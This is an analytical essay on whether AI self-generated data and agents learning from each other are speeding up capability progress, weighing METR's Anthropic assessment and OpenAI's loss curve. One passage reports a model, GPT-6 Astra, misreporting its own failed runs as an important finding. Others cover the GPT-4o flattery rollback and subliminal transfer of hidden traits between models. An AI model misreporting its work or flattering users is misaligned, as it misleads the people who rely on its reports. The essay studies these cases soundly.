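Huan and colleagues, in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), evaluated more than 20 open models and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics had gained little elsewhere. When they trained one 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone, the effect on other subjects depended heavily on the training method. Reinforcement learning also improved the model in other subjects, while imitating worked solutions often made it worse at them.

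Whether training in one area helps in another also depends on the subject. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) describes training on 92,000 problems from six areas. Training on other areas improved performance in mathematics, code and science, which are common in pretraining text. Performance on logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables improved mainly when the model trained on those same tasks. Transfer may depend on what the model learned in pretraining. If so, reinforcement learning on code would help least in the areas where the model knows least.

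Both studies measured transfer on benchmarks with definite answers, so we can't tell from them whether the skills transfer to tasks that require judgement. The evidence from current models is only indirect, and not encouraging. Progress on WeirdML did not accelerate even though it tests coding with checkable results, and models among the best at agentic work scored near chance on TASTE.

### Two readings of the evidence

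Models may be improving faster on work that is easy to check than on other work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on Epoch AI's own work by the standards Epoch applies to its employees. The best two met 65% of the requirements on average, and models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported the failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. The code for such an experiment can run without errors and pass every test even when the result makes no sense, and noticing the problem takes judgement.

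Alternatively, AI may be improving at hard-to-check work too, but from a lower starting point. In the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators compare AI agents' work on real freelance projects, such as architecture and video, with the work of paid professionals. The best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index launched. By July 2026 the figure was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from their tests because Claude Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try.

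The second reading is right about the direction of progress, but that doesn't establish premise 3. The newer agents on the Remote Labor Index also had better supporting software, and better pretraining or more demonstrations by human experts could have raised their scores without self-generated data. The direct evidence that a data-generation loop improves work outside its own subject still comes from small models and from tests with answer keys.

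## Learning shared between agents

An agent working on a long project may wait months for a single result. A million agents on different projects would together produce results every minute, so if each could learn from all the others, slow feedback would matter much less. Inter-agent learning means one agent improves because of what other agents did or found. Teamwork alone doesn't count, because agents can finish a job together without getting better at the next one.

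Lessons can pass between agents in four main ways:

| Channel | What passes between agents | How fast | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled experience | Changes to a shared set of weights | Hours to months | Rare lessons, and sometimes older skills |
| Training on another model's outputs | Text the other model wrote | One training run | Whatever the other model knows but didn't write |
| Shared notes and skill libraries | Written advice, records, code | Seconds | Skills that are hard to put into words |
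| Competition | Harder opponents | Weeks of training | Anything that doesn't help win |

### Pooling experience in one set of weights

A developer can run many copies of a model on different tasks. The training algorithm uses each copy's successes and failures to calculate a small change to every weight. It then averages these changes and applies the result to all the copies, so each copy is also updated using tasks it never saw.

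Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, often contrasts sharing weights between copies of a model with human teaching. A sentence carries perhaps a hundred bits, while copies of a large model can exchange billions or trillions of bits by sharing weights. But the copies learn far less information than they transmit. If 10,000 copies each finish one pass-or-fail task, the results contain at most 10,000 bits, even if synchronizing the weights means transferring terabytes of data.

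Some products already learn this way. The code editor Cursor has a model called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), the company describes a reward of 0.75 when the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects it and 0 when the model suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

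The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when it has at least a 25% chance of being right. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day. Releasing a new version and collecting enough data for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and had fewer to dismiss.

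Other products learn much less from their users. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (2026) describes a system at Pinterest that learns from logged interactions how to weight the predictions of a ranking model. It can only choose among weightings that engineers defined in advance, and the ranking model stays fixed. These limits make the system easy to review but prevent it from learning new skills.

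Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* defines continual learning as regularly updating a model based on its use, instead of finishing training and then serving it with fixed weights. The essay distinguishes this from releasing models more often, which developers can do by taking snapshots from one long training run. Frequent releases can look like continual learning from the outside even if the model has learned nothing from its users.

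### Training on another agent's outputs

A model can learn from another model's text with much less compute than it would need to find the same answers itself. DeepSeek tested this with a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen series. After more than 10,000 steps of its own reinforcement learning, the model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. A version trained only on about 800,000 examples DeepSeek prepared with its larger R1 model scored 72.6%.

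Learning shared between agents mainly helps weaker models catch up. If Anthropic's Opus models improved quickly in 2026 partly by training on the outputs of Mythos, as dprkay suggested, their improvement should slow as they approach Mythos's level of capability.

Models of equal ability can also teach each other if they have learned different things. In *Multiagent Finetuning*, Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025) had several copies of one model debate each problem and used the majority answer as the label. Each copy then trained on different examples, so the copies specialized. With Microsoft's small model Phi-3, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 58.8% to 66.0% over five rounds, and accuracy kept improving for more rounds than when a single copy trained on its own outputs. Majority votes carry the same risk of wrong labels here as in R-Zero.

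### Shared notes and skill libraries

Written memory is the fastest way for agents to share what they learn because it requires no training. One agent records what worked, and any other agent can read the record before its next task. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that keeps a playbook of advice drawn from its own attempts. On AppWorld, which tests agents on simulated apps such as email and payments, the playbook raised the average score of an agent running on DeepSeek-V3.1 from 42.4% to 59.4%.

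Zhang and colleagues also showed how easily such notes can go wrong in an earlier method, where the model rewrote its whole memory after each task. At step 60 the memory held 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model condensed the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had scored with no memory. Their own method adds and edits separate entries so that one bad summary can't wipe out the rest.

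Some skills may be impossible to pass on in writing. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, compares written memory to teaching the saxophone by letting each student make one attempt, then giving the next student notes on what went wrong. He found that even Claude Code, a programming agent, often undid an optimization they had worked out together, because its summary of the session left out the reason for it. Finding the right note is also difficult. Pathways AI describes Claude, using its memory system, answering a question about fruit flies and then explaining how the question relates to the user's job search.

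Developers can also train the lessons in an agent's notes into a model's weights. *Experience-Driven Online Learning for Agentic Recommender Systems* (2026) describes training a student model to imitate a teacher that can see a relevant lesson from past interactions. The student writes a response without seeing the lesson, and training moves its probabilities toward those the teacher would have given. After enough rounds, the student should behave as if it had read the lesson.

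Populations of agents can also share discoveries. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), coding agents rewrote their own tools and working methods, and each new generation could draw on the whole group's records. The best agent solved 71.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 56.7% for an earlier system in which each agent built only on its own ancestors. This is good evidence that sharing helps when tests can show which discoveries work.

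### Competition among a population

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, is the best-known early case of learning through competition. An agent that trains only against its latest self can go in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors, because it forgets how to beat a strategy once its opponent stops using it. Vinyals and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, instead trained a league of 12 agents:

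- Three main agents, one for each of the game's three races, learned to beat everyone, including old versions of themselves.
- Three exploiters looked for weaknesses in the current main agents.
- Six more exploiters looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole.

The league regularly saved copies of its agents as future opponents and had almost 900 players after 44 days. The final agents ranked above 99.8% of rated human players, while the version that had only imitated human games ranked above 84%. In a smaller comparison, adding the exploiters raised a main agent's Elo rating from 1,540 to 1,824, enough to win about five games in six against the version trained without them.

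The main agent learns what an exploiter has discovered only by losing to it, because the exploiter shares no notes or weights. Learning this way is slow, but it gives the main agent a new problem at about the right level of difficulty. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues hoped for this effect when they proposed that societies of agents could keep generating new data.

*Digital Red Queen* (2026) used language models to write programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash each other. Each new program had to beat all its predecessors. The programs got better against human-written opponents they had never faced. But programs from separate runs also came to behave more alike, which suggests that competition does not guarantee endless variety, even against changing opponents.

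### A million copies with different jobs

Patel offers the best-known argument that shared learning could transform AI. A person who learns a job improves only at that job. If AI models could learn at work as people do, copies of one model could take jobs throughout the economy and merge what they learned. The model would in effect be learning every job at once, and Patel thinks it might quickly become superintelligent without further progress in algorithms. Hinton makes the same point by imagining 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one of them learns it.

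The argument assumes that:

1. The copies can learn from ordinary work, with its vague and delayed feedback.
2. Their experiences differ enough for a thousand copies to learn much more than one.
3. Training can combine the lessons without losing old skills or spreading mistakes.
4. Employers and customers allow developers to pool the data.

Patel himself doubted that the first condition would hold soon. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person, for any white-collar work. In a later essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he expected companies to release early forms of continual learning within a year but thought human-level learning might take another 5 to 10 years. He therefore didn't expect the first company that made progress on the problem to pull far ahead of its competitors.

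### How much a thousand similar agents can learn

If all the copies run into the same situations and make the same mistakes, most of their experience is redundant. Statisticians have the same problem when they survey people who live together and tend to give similar answers. If n agents each measure the same thing, and c is the correlation between any two of their results, their average is as accurate as one from this many independent agents:

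effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × c)

For 1,000 agents with a correlation c of 0.05, this gives an effective number of 1,000 / 50.95, or about 20. The effective number can't exceed 1/c, however many agents a developer adds.

| Correlation | 10 agents | 1,000 agents | 1,000,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 500 | 999 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |

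Nobody has published a good estimate of c for AI agents at work, but there are reasons to expect more than a trivial correlation. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Copies of one model have the same weights, so their errors probably overlap even more than those of different models.

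The correlation would be low if the copies worked for different customers, met different problems and got feedback from sources that don't share errors. Developers could also have copies try different approaches. Patel's copies have different jobs, so their experiences should overlap less than those of 1,000 copies answering similar customer emails. But if only one copy does a job, no other copy can confirm or correct what it learns about that job.

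Suppose a million copies are spread evenly over 1,000 occupations, and their experiences have a correlation of 0.05 within each occupation and none between occupations. The 1,000 copies in each occupation would provide about as much information as 20 independent ones. After a year, every copy could have about 20 years of independent experience in each of the 1,000 occupations, far more than any person could have. Increasing the number of copies to ten million would add almost nothing unless the extra copies did new kinds of work.

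The formula understates how much extra copies help with rare events. If a certain kind of equipment failure happens once in 100,000 working days, a person with a 40-year career has about a 10% chance of ever seeing it, while 1,000 copies at separate sites would together see one about every 100 days. Adding copies keeps turning up cases like this long after it has stopped improving what the model knows about a typical day.

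### Forgetting, contagion and private data

Training a model on new material can erase old skills, because it changes the weights that store them. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) measures this damage when a small model learns new facts. After ordinary training, the model's score on a separate set of general-knowledge questions fell by 89%. The drop was 71% with a popular method that takes less computing and updates only a small set of added weights. The paper's method changes only the memory slots that the new facts use most, and the drop was 11% for about the same amount of new learning. Developers can also mix old material into each update, but updates then take more computing as the number of skills to protect grows.

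Shared updates can spread mistakes as well as skills. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model flattered users too much. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened other training signals that had kept flattery in check. A shared update like this affects every conversation with the model, whereas an employee who learns to flatter customers affects only one office.

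Checking the material that agents share may not reveal the unwanted traits it passes on. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a model that it loved owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained another copy of the original model on those numbers. The second copy then named owls as its favorite animal in more than 60% of its answers, up from 12% before the training. The effect appeared when the two models shared a base model, as merged copies always do, and generally disappeared when their base models differed.

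Much of the most useful experience is also private. OpenAI and Anthropic have excluded business customers' data from training by default, and law firms and hospitals have strong reasons to keep their data excluded. Interconnects argues that it may be better for a model to remember past chats with each user, or for personal models to learn on users' own devices. Either approach would make an assistant better for its user, but would not share what it learned with other copies.

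Technical methods can get around part of this problem. *FlexOlmo* (Shi and colleagues, 2025) lets each data owner train an extra module locally, alongside a fixed copy of a public model. Developers then combine the modules without seeing the data, and an owner can withdraw a module later. Across 31 tests, the combined model did 41% better on average than the public model alone. Merging a few modules trained on fixed datasets is far easier than merging what a million workers learn each day, but the result weakens the claim that private data can never be pooled.

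### How the power of a swarm grows

A swarm is a large group of agents working in parallel on one problem. In 2026, thousands of OpenAI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize. ClawBeat's *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026) reports that the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and that people did nothing except set the goals and change the direction once. If there were 10,000 agents, each sent a message about every 20 minutes on average. Mollick had expected that people would have to design how agents work together, much as they design companies, but now thinks AI can learn to do that too (*The Dot and the Swarm*, 2026).

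Ord has studied how a swarm's power grows with its size. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, Ord found that a swarm of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to do equally well, but only half as many per agent. Since the agents work at the same time, the swarm could finish in half the time. More generally, ten times as many agents were worth only three to five times as many tokens from one agent:

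equivalent tokens from one agent = tokens per agent × n^λ

Here n is the number of agents, and λ, which economists call the "stepping on toes" parameter, is higher the less they duplicate or obstruct each other's work. If ten times as many agents are worth three to five times as much, λ is between about 0.5 and 0.7. If agents never got in each other's way, λ would be 1.

| Agents | Speed-up if each tenfold increase is worth 3× | Total tokens | Speed-up if it is worth 5× | Total tokens |
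|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3× | 3.3× | 5× | 2× |
| 100 | 9× | 11× | 25× | 4× |
| 10,000 | 81× | 123× | 625× | 16× |

The last row assumes that the pattern continues for very large swarms. Even so, the result suggests faster progress than Ord expected. He had hoped for a lower λ, which would have made it harder for swarms of AI researchers to set off an explosion in capabilities.

Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, is more skeptical. He finds that adding agents mostly increases speed, while the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop. His account is partly compatible with Ord's because Ord's formula counts tokens, and scores usually rise with the logarithm of the tokens a model uses. If ten times as many tokens from one agent add 10 points to a score, ten times as many agents add about 5 to 7. Each further 5 to 7 points takes another tenfold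 increase in agents.

The structure of a task also limits how much a swarm can speed it up. Chai (2026), in *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, models a task as a network of steps, each of which can start only when the steps it depends on are finished. If a project has 100 one-hour steps and the longest chain of dependent steps is 20, a single agent needs 100 hours and a swarm needs at least 20. Quality can suffer too. Cursor had a swarm build a web browser from scratch. Lin writes in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that the browser worked as a proof of concept but fell far short of polished software.

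Swarms may do relatively better on tasks too large for one agent's context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself* describes a single agent checking a codebase of 2.4 million tokens for security flaws. After checking about 7% of the code, it had used 27.7 million tokens, 95% of them to reread its own transcript. Ord accepts that a single agent probably loses efficiency once it has to summarize its earlier work to make room. But agents in a swarm also have to send each other summaries, so he isn't sure how much this changes the comparison.

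Working in a swarm doesn't change the agents' weights, so what they discover helps later agents only if someone saves it as notes or training data. OpenAI's swarm produced a proof and 2.7 million messages, and the messages may be valuable training data on how to divide up a hard problem.

### One-time gains and lasting ones

Learning from a stronger model gives a one-time gain, because the student's progress slows as it approaches the teacher's level. With shared notes, performance also tends to rise quickly and then level off. The first few hundred lessons fix the most common mistakes, and after that the agent is limited by how well it can find and use the notes.

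Pooling agents' experience could make capability jump once and then grow at a faster but steady rate. The jump would come from the lessons that deployed agents now forget at the end of each session. After that, progress would depend on how fast the agents met new situations. If capability rises with the logarithm of experience, as it does with compute, even a tenfold increase in independent experience every year would add only the same amount of capability each year. For growth to keep accelerating, better agents would have to get new kinds of work at an ever faster rate. That could happen for some years while AI spreads through the economy, but it would end once agents did most kinds of work.

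Competition between agents has the best chance of speeding up capability growth for longer, because the problems get harder as the agents improve and nobody has to write them. But it still requires a way to decide who wins. A game of StarCraft produces a winner within an hour, and AlphaStar's agents could play around the clock. Companies run by AI agents would also compete, with customers deciding who wins, but the results would take months and depend partly on luck.

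## Whether the loops are already part of the trend

Premise 4 holds that gains from self-generated data come on top of the existing trend. Recent points on the capability curves already include some of the benefit, so what matters for a forecast is whether that contribution is growing, and whether anything else is shrinking. Suppose an index rises by 15 points a year and self-generated data accounts for 4 of them:

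| Case | Points a year from self-generated data | Points a year from everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent years | 4 | 11 | 15 |
| Same contribution continues | 4 | 11 | 15 |
| Loops grow while other sources fade | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| Loops grow and other sources hold | 8 | 11 | 19 |

Only the last row is above trend. In the third row, the loops have become twice as important, but the chart looks the same as before.

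### The argument that better environments are already counted

A training environment gives an agent tasks to practice on and scores its attempts. In 2025, some people told Greenblatt that AI companies had been running reinforcement learning on poor environments, and that capability would jump once they got good ones. He replied in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* that companies had been improving their environments all along. He thought this had driven a substantial part of the progress since late 2024 and would drive more, but he didn't expect it to push progress above trend.

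Greenblatt's general point is that a steady trend is the sum of many hard-won advances, each of which feels like a breakthrough to the people working on it, and that progress would have slowed without them. A forecaster who extends the trend is therefore already assuming that new advances will keep arriving, and can't also add a speedup for the next one just because it looks promising. Greenblatt counts perhaps two advances in 20 years that were big enough to break the trend: training neural networks at substantial scale and, though he is less sure of this one, scaling up pretraining on text.

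One objection is that companies had only just begun to take environments seriously, so most of the gain was still to come. Greenblatt answers that the extra effort has to come from other projects that were probably almost as useful. Companies are always moving people and money toward whatever looks best, and the trend already reflects this. He accepts that environments could be a much better use of resources than the alternatives, but he saw little public evidence for it.

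Another objection is that companies were botching their largest training runs and would progress faster once they stopped making mistakes. Greenblatt expects some mistakes to continue, because each new run is larger than the last and often uses unfamiliar hardware. He also doubts that avoiding them could be worth more than a fourfold increase in effective compute, since a company could train at a quarter of the scale until it had solved the problems. He estimates that a fourfold increase is only about half a year of progress.

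### The argument that automation is a new cause

The harder objection for Greenblatt is that models might start building good environments themselves. Until recently, the supply of environments depended on how many engineers a company could hire. If models build them, better models would make more and better environments for their successors. A trend fitted to years when people did most of the work would not fully include this effect.

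Greenblatt agrees that such a cycle could make growth faster than exponential, much as AI that automates research could. But he sees no reason to expect a sudden threshold. Long before models can build good environments on their own, they can help people build mediocre ones, and he assumed they were already doing so. He guessed that engineers take a few days to build a new class of high-quality environments, so a model might need an 80% time horizon of at least 24 hours to build one mostly by itself. In 2025 he expected models to reach that point in about three years.

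That date now looks somewhat late. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about an hour in February 2026. If it doubled every 131 days, which is METR's rate for the 50% horizon since 2023, it would reach 24 hours in autumn 2027.

Greenblatt's reply is a stronger argument against a sudden jump than against a gradual acceleration. If automation contributes a little more each year, progress will accelerate without a clear starting point. A reader of the essay noticed a tension between this reply and Greenblatt's expectation of "substantial gains" from automating the construction of environments.

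The size of the effect depends on how much of the cost automation removes. Greenblatt estimated that training on one hard software task costs between $10 and $1,000 in compute, for 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each. He thought it could be reasonable to spend a similar amount on building the environment. Suppose an environment costs $1,000 to build and automation cuts that to $100:

| Compute to train on one environment | Total cost before | Total cost after | Environments for the same money |
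|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $1,010 | $110 | 9.2 times as many |
| $100 | $1,100 | $200 | 5.5 times as many |
| $1,000 | $2,000 | $1,100 | 1.8 times as many |

Automation helps least with the tasks that take the most compute to practice, and those are usually the long, difficult ones that frontier models still need to learn. Reusing an environment in several training runs reduces the saving further, because it spreads the cost of building the environment but not the cost of the attempts. Greenblatt also expects improvements in data generation to carry over to later models less well than other algorithmic progress does. An environment that greatly improved one model may be too easy for its successor.

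By 2026, models were improving much faster than he had expected on large software projects whose results are easy to check, as he wrote in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. His surprise doesn't show that he was wrong about environments, because faster progress from any other source would have surprised him too.

### Whether one company has pulled away

If a company's models make better training data than its competitors' models, and the gains compound, its lead should widen. AI 2027 described such a divergence beginning in late 2025, but OpenAI instead lost its clear lead, and several companies ended the year with models of about the same quality.

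According to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, Anthropic's ECI scores have risen faster than OpenAI's since late 2025, and Anthropic now sets the frontier. Earlier in 2026, Todd put Anthropic's long-run revenue growth at about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI, though revenue depends on much more than capability.

The companies are less tightly clustered than they were, but not in the way compounding would produce. Compounding should have helped OpenAI stay in front, but Anthropic started behind and overtook it. The gap is also not obviously large. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, the commentator Grendel1209 (2026) judged in November that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 was not far behind Claude Opus 5.5.

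This is fairly good evidence against a loop that gives one company a private, growing advantage, but weak evidence against loops in general, because companies hire each other's staff and can adopt each other's methods. A loop that every company runs could speed up the whole field without putting any one company ahead.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence that progress has sped up comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked there from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analyzing the data. Lorica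 (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR's main measurement is the slope of AECI. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4.

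Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the speedup. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case its own record may be the better guide.

Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased internal models rule out the possibility, left open by the public models alone, that Mythos was a single step up and the slope otherwise stayed the same. He notes that the internal models helped raise the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9. However, dprkay noticed that two of them share dates with public models and differ from them by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the new rate. dprkay infers that each pair consists of two versions of the same pretrained model. If so, the chart has fewer independent data points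 than it appears to.

METR guesses that a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, is due to AI. It calls this judgment substantially uncertain. The table applies the 80% to several of METR's estimates, assuming the index used to rise by 15 points a year:

| Speedup | New rate (points a year) | Extra points a year | Extra points due to AI, at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest across methods) | 16.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
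| 1.4 (all developers) | 21 | 6 | 4.8 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 28.5 | 13.5 | 10.8 |
| 2.9 (highest across methods) | 43.5 | 28.5 | 22.8 |

The part due to AI could therefore be almost nothing or more than the entire old rate. METR is more confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speedup. It also thinks causes other than AI probably played a larger role in late 2025, when the speedup began.

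The slope is public, but readers can't check the argument about its cause, because Anthropic redacted the reasoning behind the 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR quotes its explanation that the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." That motive is plausible, since explaining why research has sped up would help competitors do the same.

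Anthropic's own figures were close to METR's. In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. METR wrote in its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

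These figures show that Anthropic's staff had reached a similar estimate of the speed several months before METR did. They do not independently confirm METR's result, because METR worked from Anthropic's data.

### Reasoning training that reached Anthropic late

nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation that doesn't involve AI doing research. When ECI began rising about twice as fast in 2024, as reasoning models arrived, most of the change came from OpenAI. Its models sped up, overtook the others and set the frontier for a while. Anthropic's models showed no such change that year. Their slope roughly doubled in late 2025, and the change is visible on Epoch AI's public index without any internal models.

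On this account, each company sped up once, by about the same factor, at a different time. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either change, so it was still faster after both rates doubled. The frontier is not moving at four times its original rate. nostalgebraist therefore questions whether the second change needs a new cause, since Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning a year after OpenAI did.

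The explanation fits METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers. If only one company's slope doubled, combining its models with everyone else's should give a smaller increase. The explanation also fits METR's view that something other than AI contributed to the start of the speedup.

Anthropic released a model with a reasoning mode, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before the break. So the explanation works only if the company took most of the year to expand that kind of training, which is possible but hard to check from outside.

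The two sides disagree most about why progress has stayed fast. METR thinks AI assistance has replaced the original causes. nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's trend line stayed roughly straight after its own break, at a time when coding agents were too weak to explain it. Twelve months of steady, faster progress would therefore be expected under either explanation.

### Research activity at OpenAI

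If AI assistance doubled Anthropic's pace, it should have had a noticeable effect at OpenAI, which has models of similar quality. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described researchers using coding agents all day, writing code faster and running more experiments. OpenAI thought agents were meaningfully speeding up its research, but warned that overall progress probably would not increase as much as coding speed or the number of experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks.

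OpenAI's November follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), measured what agents use, how researchers work and what they produce. Grendel1209 thinks its figures weaken METR's conclusion. Researchers' use of agents had grown about tenfold since July, and the increase in code changed per person, taken at face value, suggested an eightfold gain in productivity. But the number of experiments per researcher had almost leveled off.

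That is a problem for any claim that more code means proportionally more research, but less of one for METR's claim about Anthropic. Experiments need chips, so their number can level off when compute runs short, even while agents help researchers choose better experiments and find mistakes sooner. To settle the matter, we would need to know how much each experiment improves the models, which a count of experiments doesn't measure.

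### The break in OpenAI's loss curve

OpenAI's pretraining loss shows a sharper break than AECI. OpenAI's chief scientist published the figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) to argue that companies should use loss to compare models and set shared safety standards. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would show competitors more clearly where the company stands.

Cotra, Denain and their colleague Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity fell by 2% a year in the first period and 14% a year in the second. The fit leaves out an unreleased internal model, which Mowshowitz describes as further ahead still.

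The factor of seven depends partly on treating the earlier period as a slow, steady decline. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A fall of 0.08 would take more than three and a half years at 0.022 a year, but the two models came out within about a year of each other. So most of the decline before 2026 happened in one step, followed by a long plateau, and the first line averages the two.

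The change looks much smaller over a longer period. By November 2026, OpenAI had a model with a loss of about 0.76. Loss had fallen by an average of 0.04 a year since GPT-4 in March 2023, about twice the slow rate and roughly a quarter of the fast one.

The loss is measured before reinforcement learning, so loops in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes could have contributed to this break only indirectly, by producing text that OpenAI then used in pretraining. The AECI slope reflects both pretraining and reinforcement learning, so the two breaks may have different causes.

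### Two years of pretraining work arriving at once

gw attributes the rapid fall in loss to a backlog of research that OpenAI could use only once it had solved its problems with scaling up pretraining. In support, gw cites Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as the result of two years of research coming together. OpenAI also had more computing power than its pretrained models had exploited.

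gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2, while outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months. That leaves time for several overlapping runs, each larger than the one before. gw calls this the null hypothesis, the ordinary explanation that any more dramatic one has to improve on, and faults METR's analysis for leaving it out.

Mowshowitz's reading of the chart gives this some support. GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5, a much larger model from early 2025, so part of the improvement in 2026 was a return to a level OpenAI had already reached. That can't explain the later fall to 0.76, which is well below GPT-4.5's 0.876.

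Greenblatt's limit on how much a company can gain by fixing a botched run is not a strong objection here. He was considering companies that lose some efficiency in each large run, whereas gw describes one that had also been unable to apply two years of new methods at full scale. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, those two years of methods would be equivalent to about 36 times as much compute.

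The backlog and AI assistance could both be part of the explanation. Coding agents may have helped OpenAI's engineers fix whatever had prevented larger runs. In that case the gain would have come sooner because of AI, but its size would still depend on how much unused research had accumulated.

### A possible measurement artifact

Ord is concerned that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it but accepts that it is possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. The small size matters less than it would in an opinion poll, because every model predicts the same tokens. If the set happens to be unusually hard, it raises every model's loss, and the effect largely cancels out when models are compared.

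A test set that suits some models better than others creates a bias that doesn't cancel. OpenAI used material from its own codebase. If its newer models trained on more code, or on code written in a similar style, their loss on this set would fall faster than their loss on other writing. Model-written code in the training data could have the same effect. The curve would then show a real improvement that is narrower than a general gain in intelligence.

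Changes in how a model splits text into tokens can also distort the curve. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for this. If a new tokenizer splits the same passage into 10% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the passage as well as before has the same total loss over fewer tokens, so its loss per token rises from, say, 0.90 to 1.00. A later model could therefore improve by 10% and show no improvement on the curve. This error would make the years before 2026 look too flat, and so the break too sharp.

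The models' achievements are evidence against the view that the whole break is a measurement artifact. overfeed.news reports that, according to OpenAI, the model with a loss of about 0.76 was the one that started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Better reinforcement learning could have produced those results without any change in pretraining, but their arrival just as a faulty measurement began to fall would be a surprising coincidence.

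### What each explanation predicts

All four explanations fit the data so far, but they differ about 2027.

| Explanation | What should happen next | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistance speeds up research (METR) | Progress stays fast or speeds up as models improve, at every company with similar agents | Progress falls back while the models keep getting better at research work |
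| Reasoning training reached Anthropic late (nostalgebraist) | Anthropic's line stays straight at about twice its old slope | A second large rise in the slope at Anthropic or OpenAI |
| OpenAI released a backlog of pretraining work (gw) | The loss falls more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog | A fall of about 0.156 a year that lasts through 2027 |
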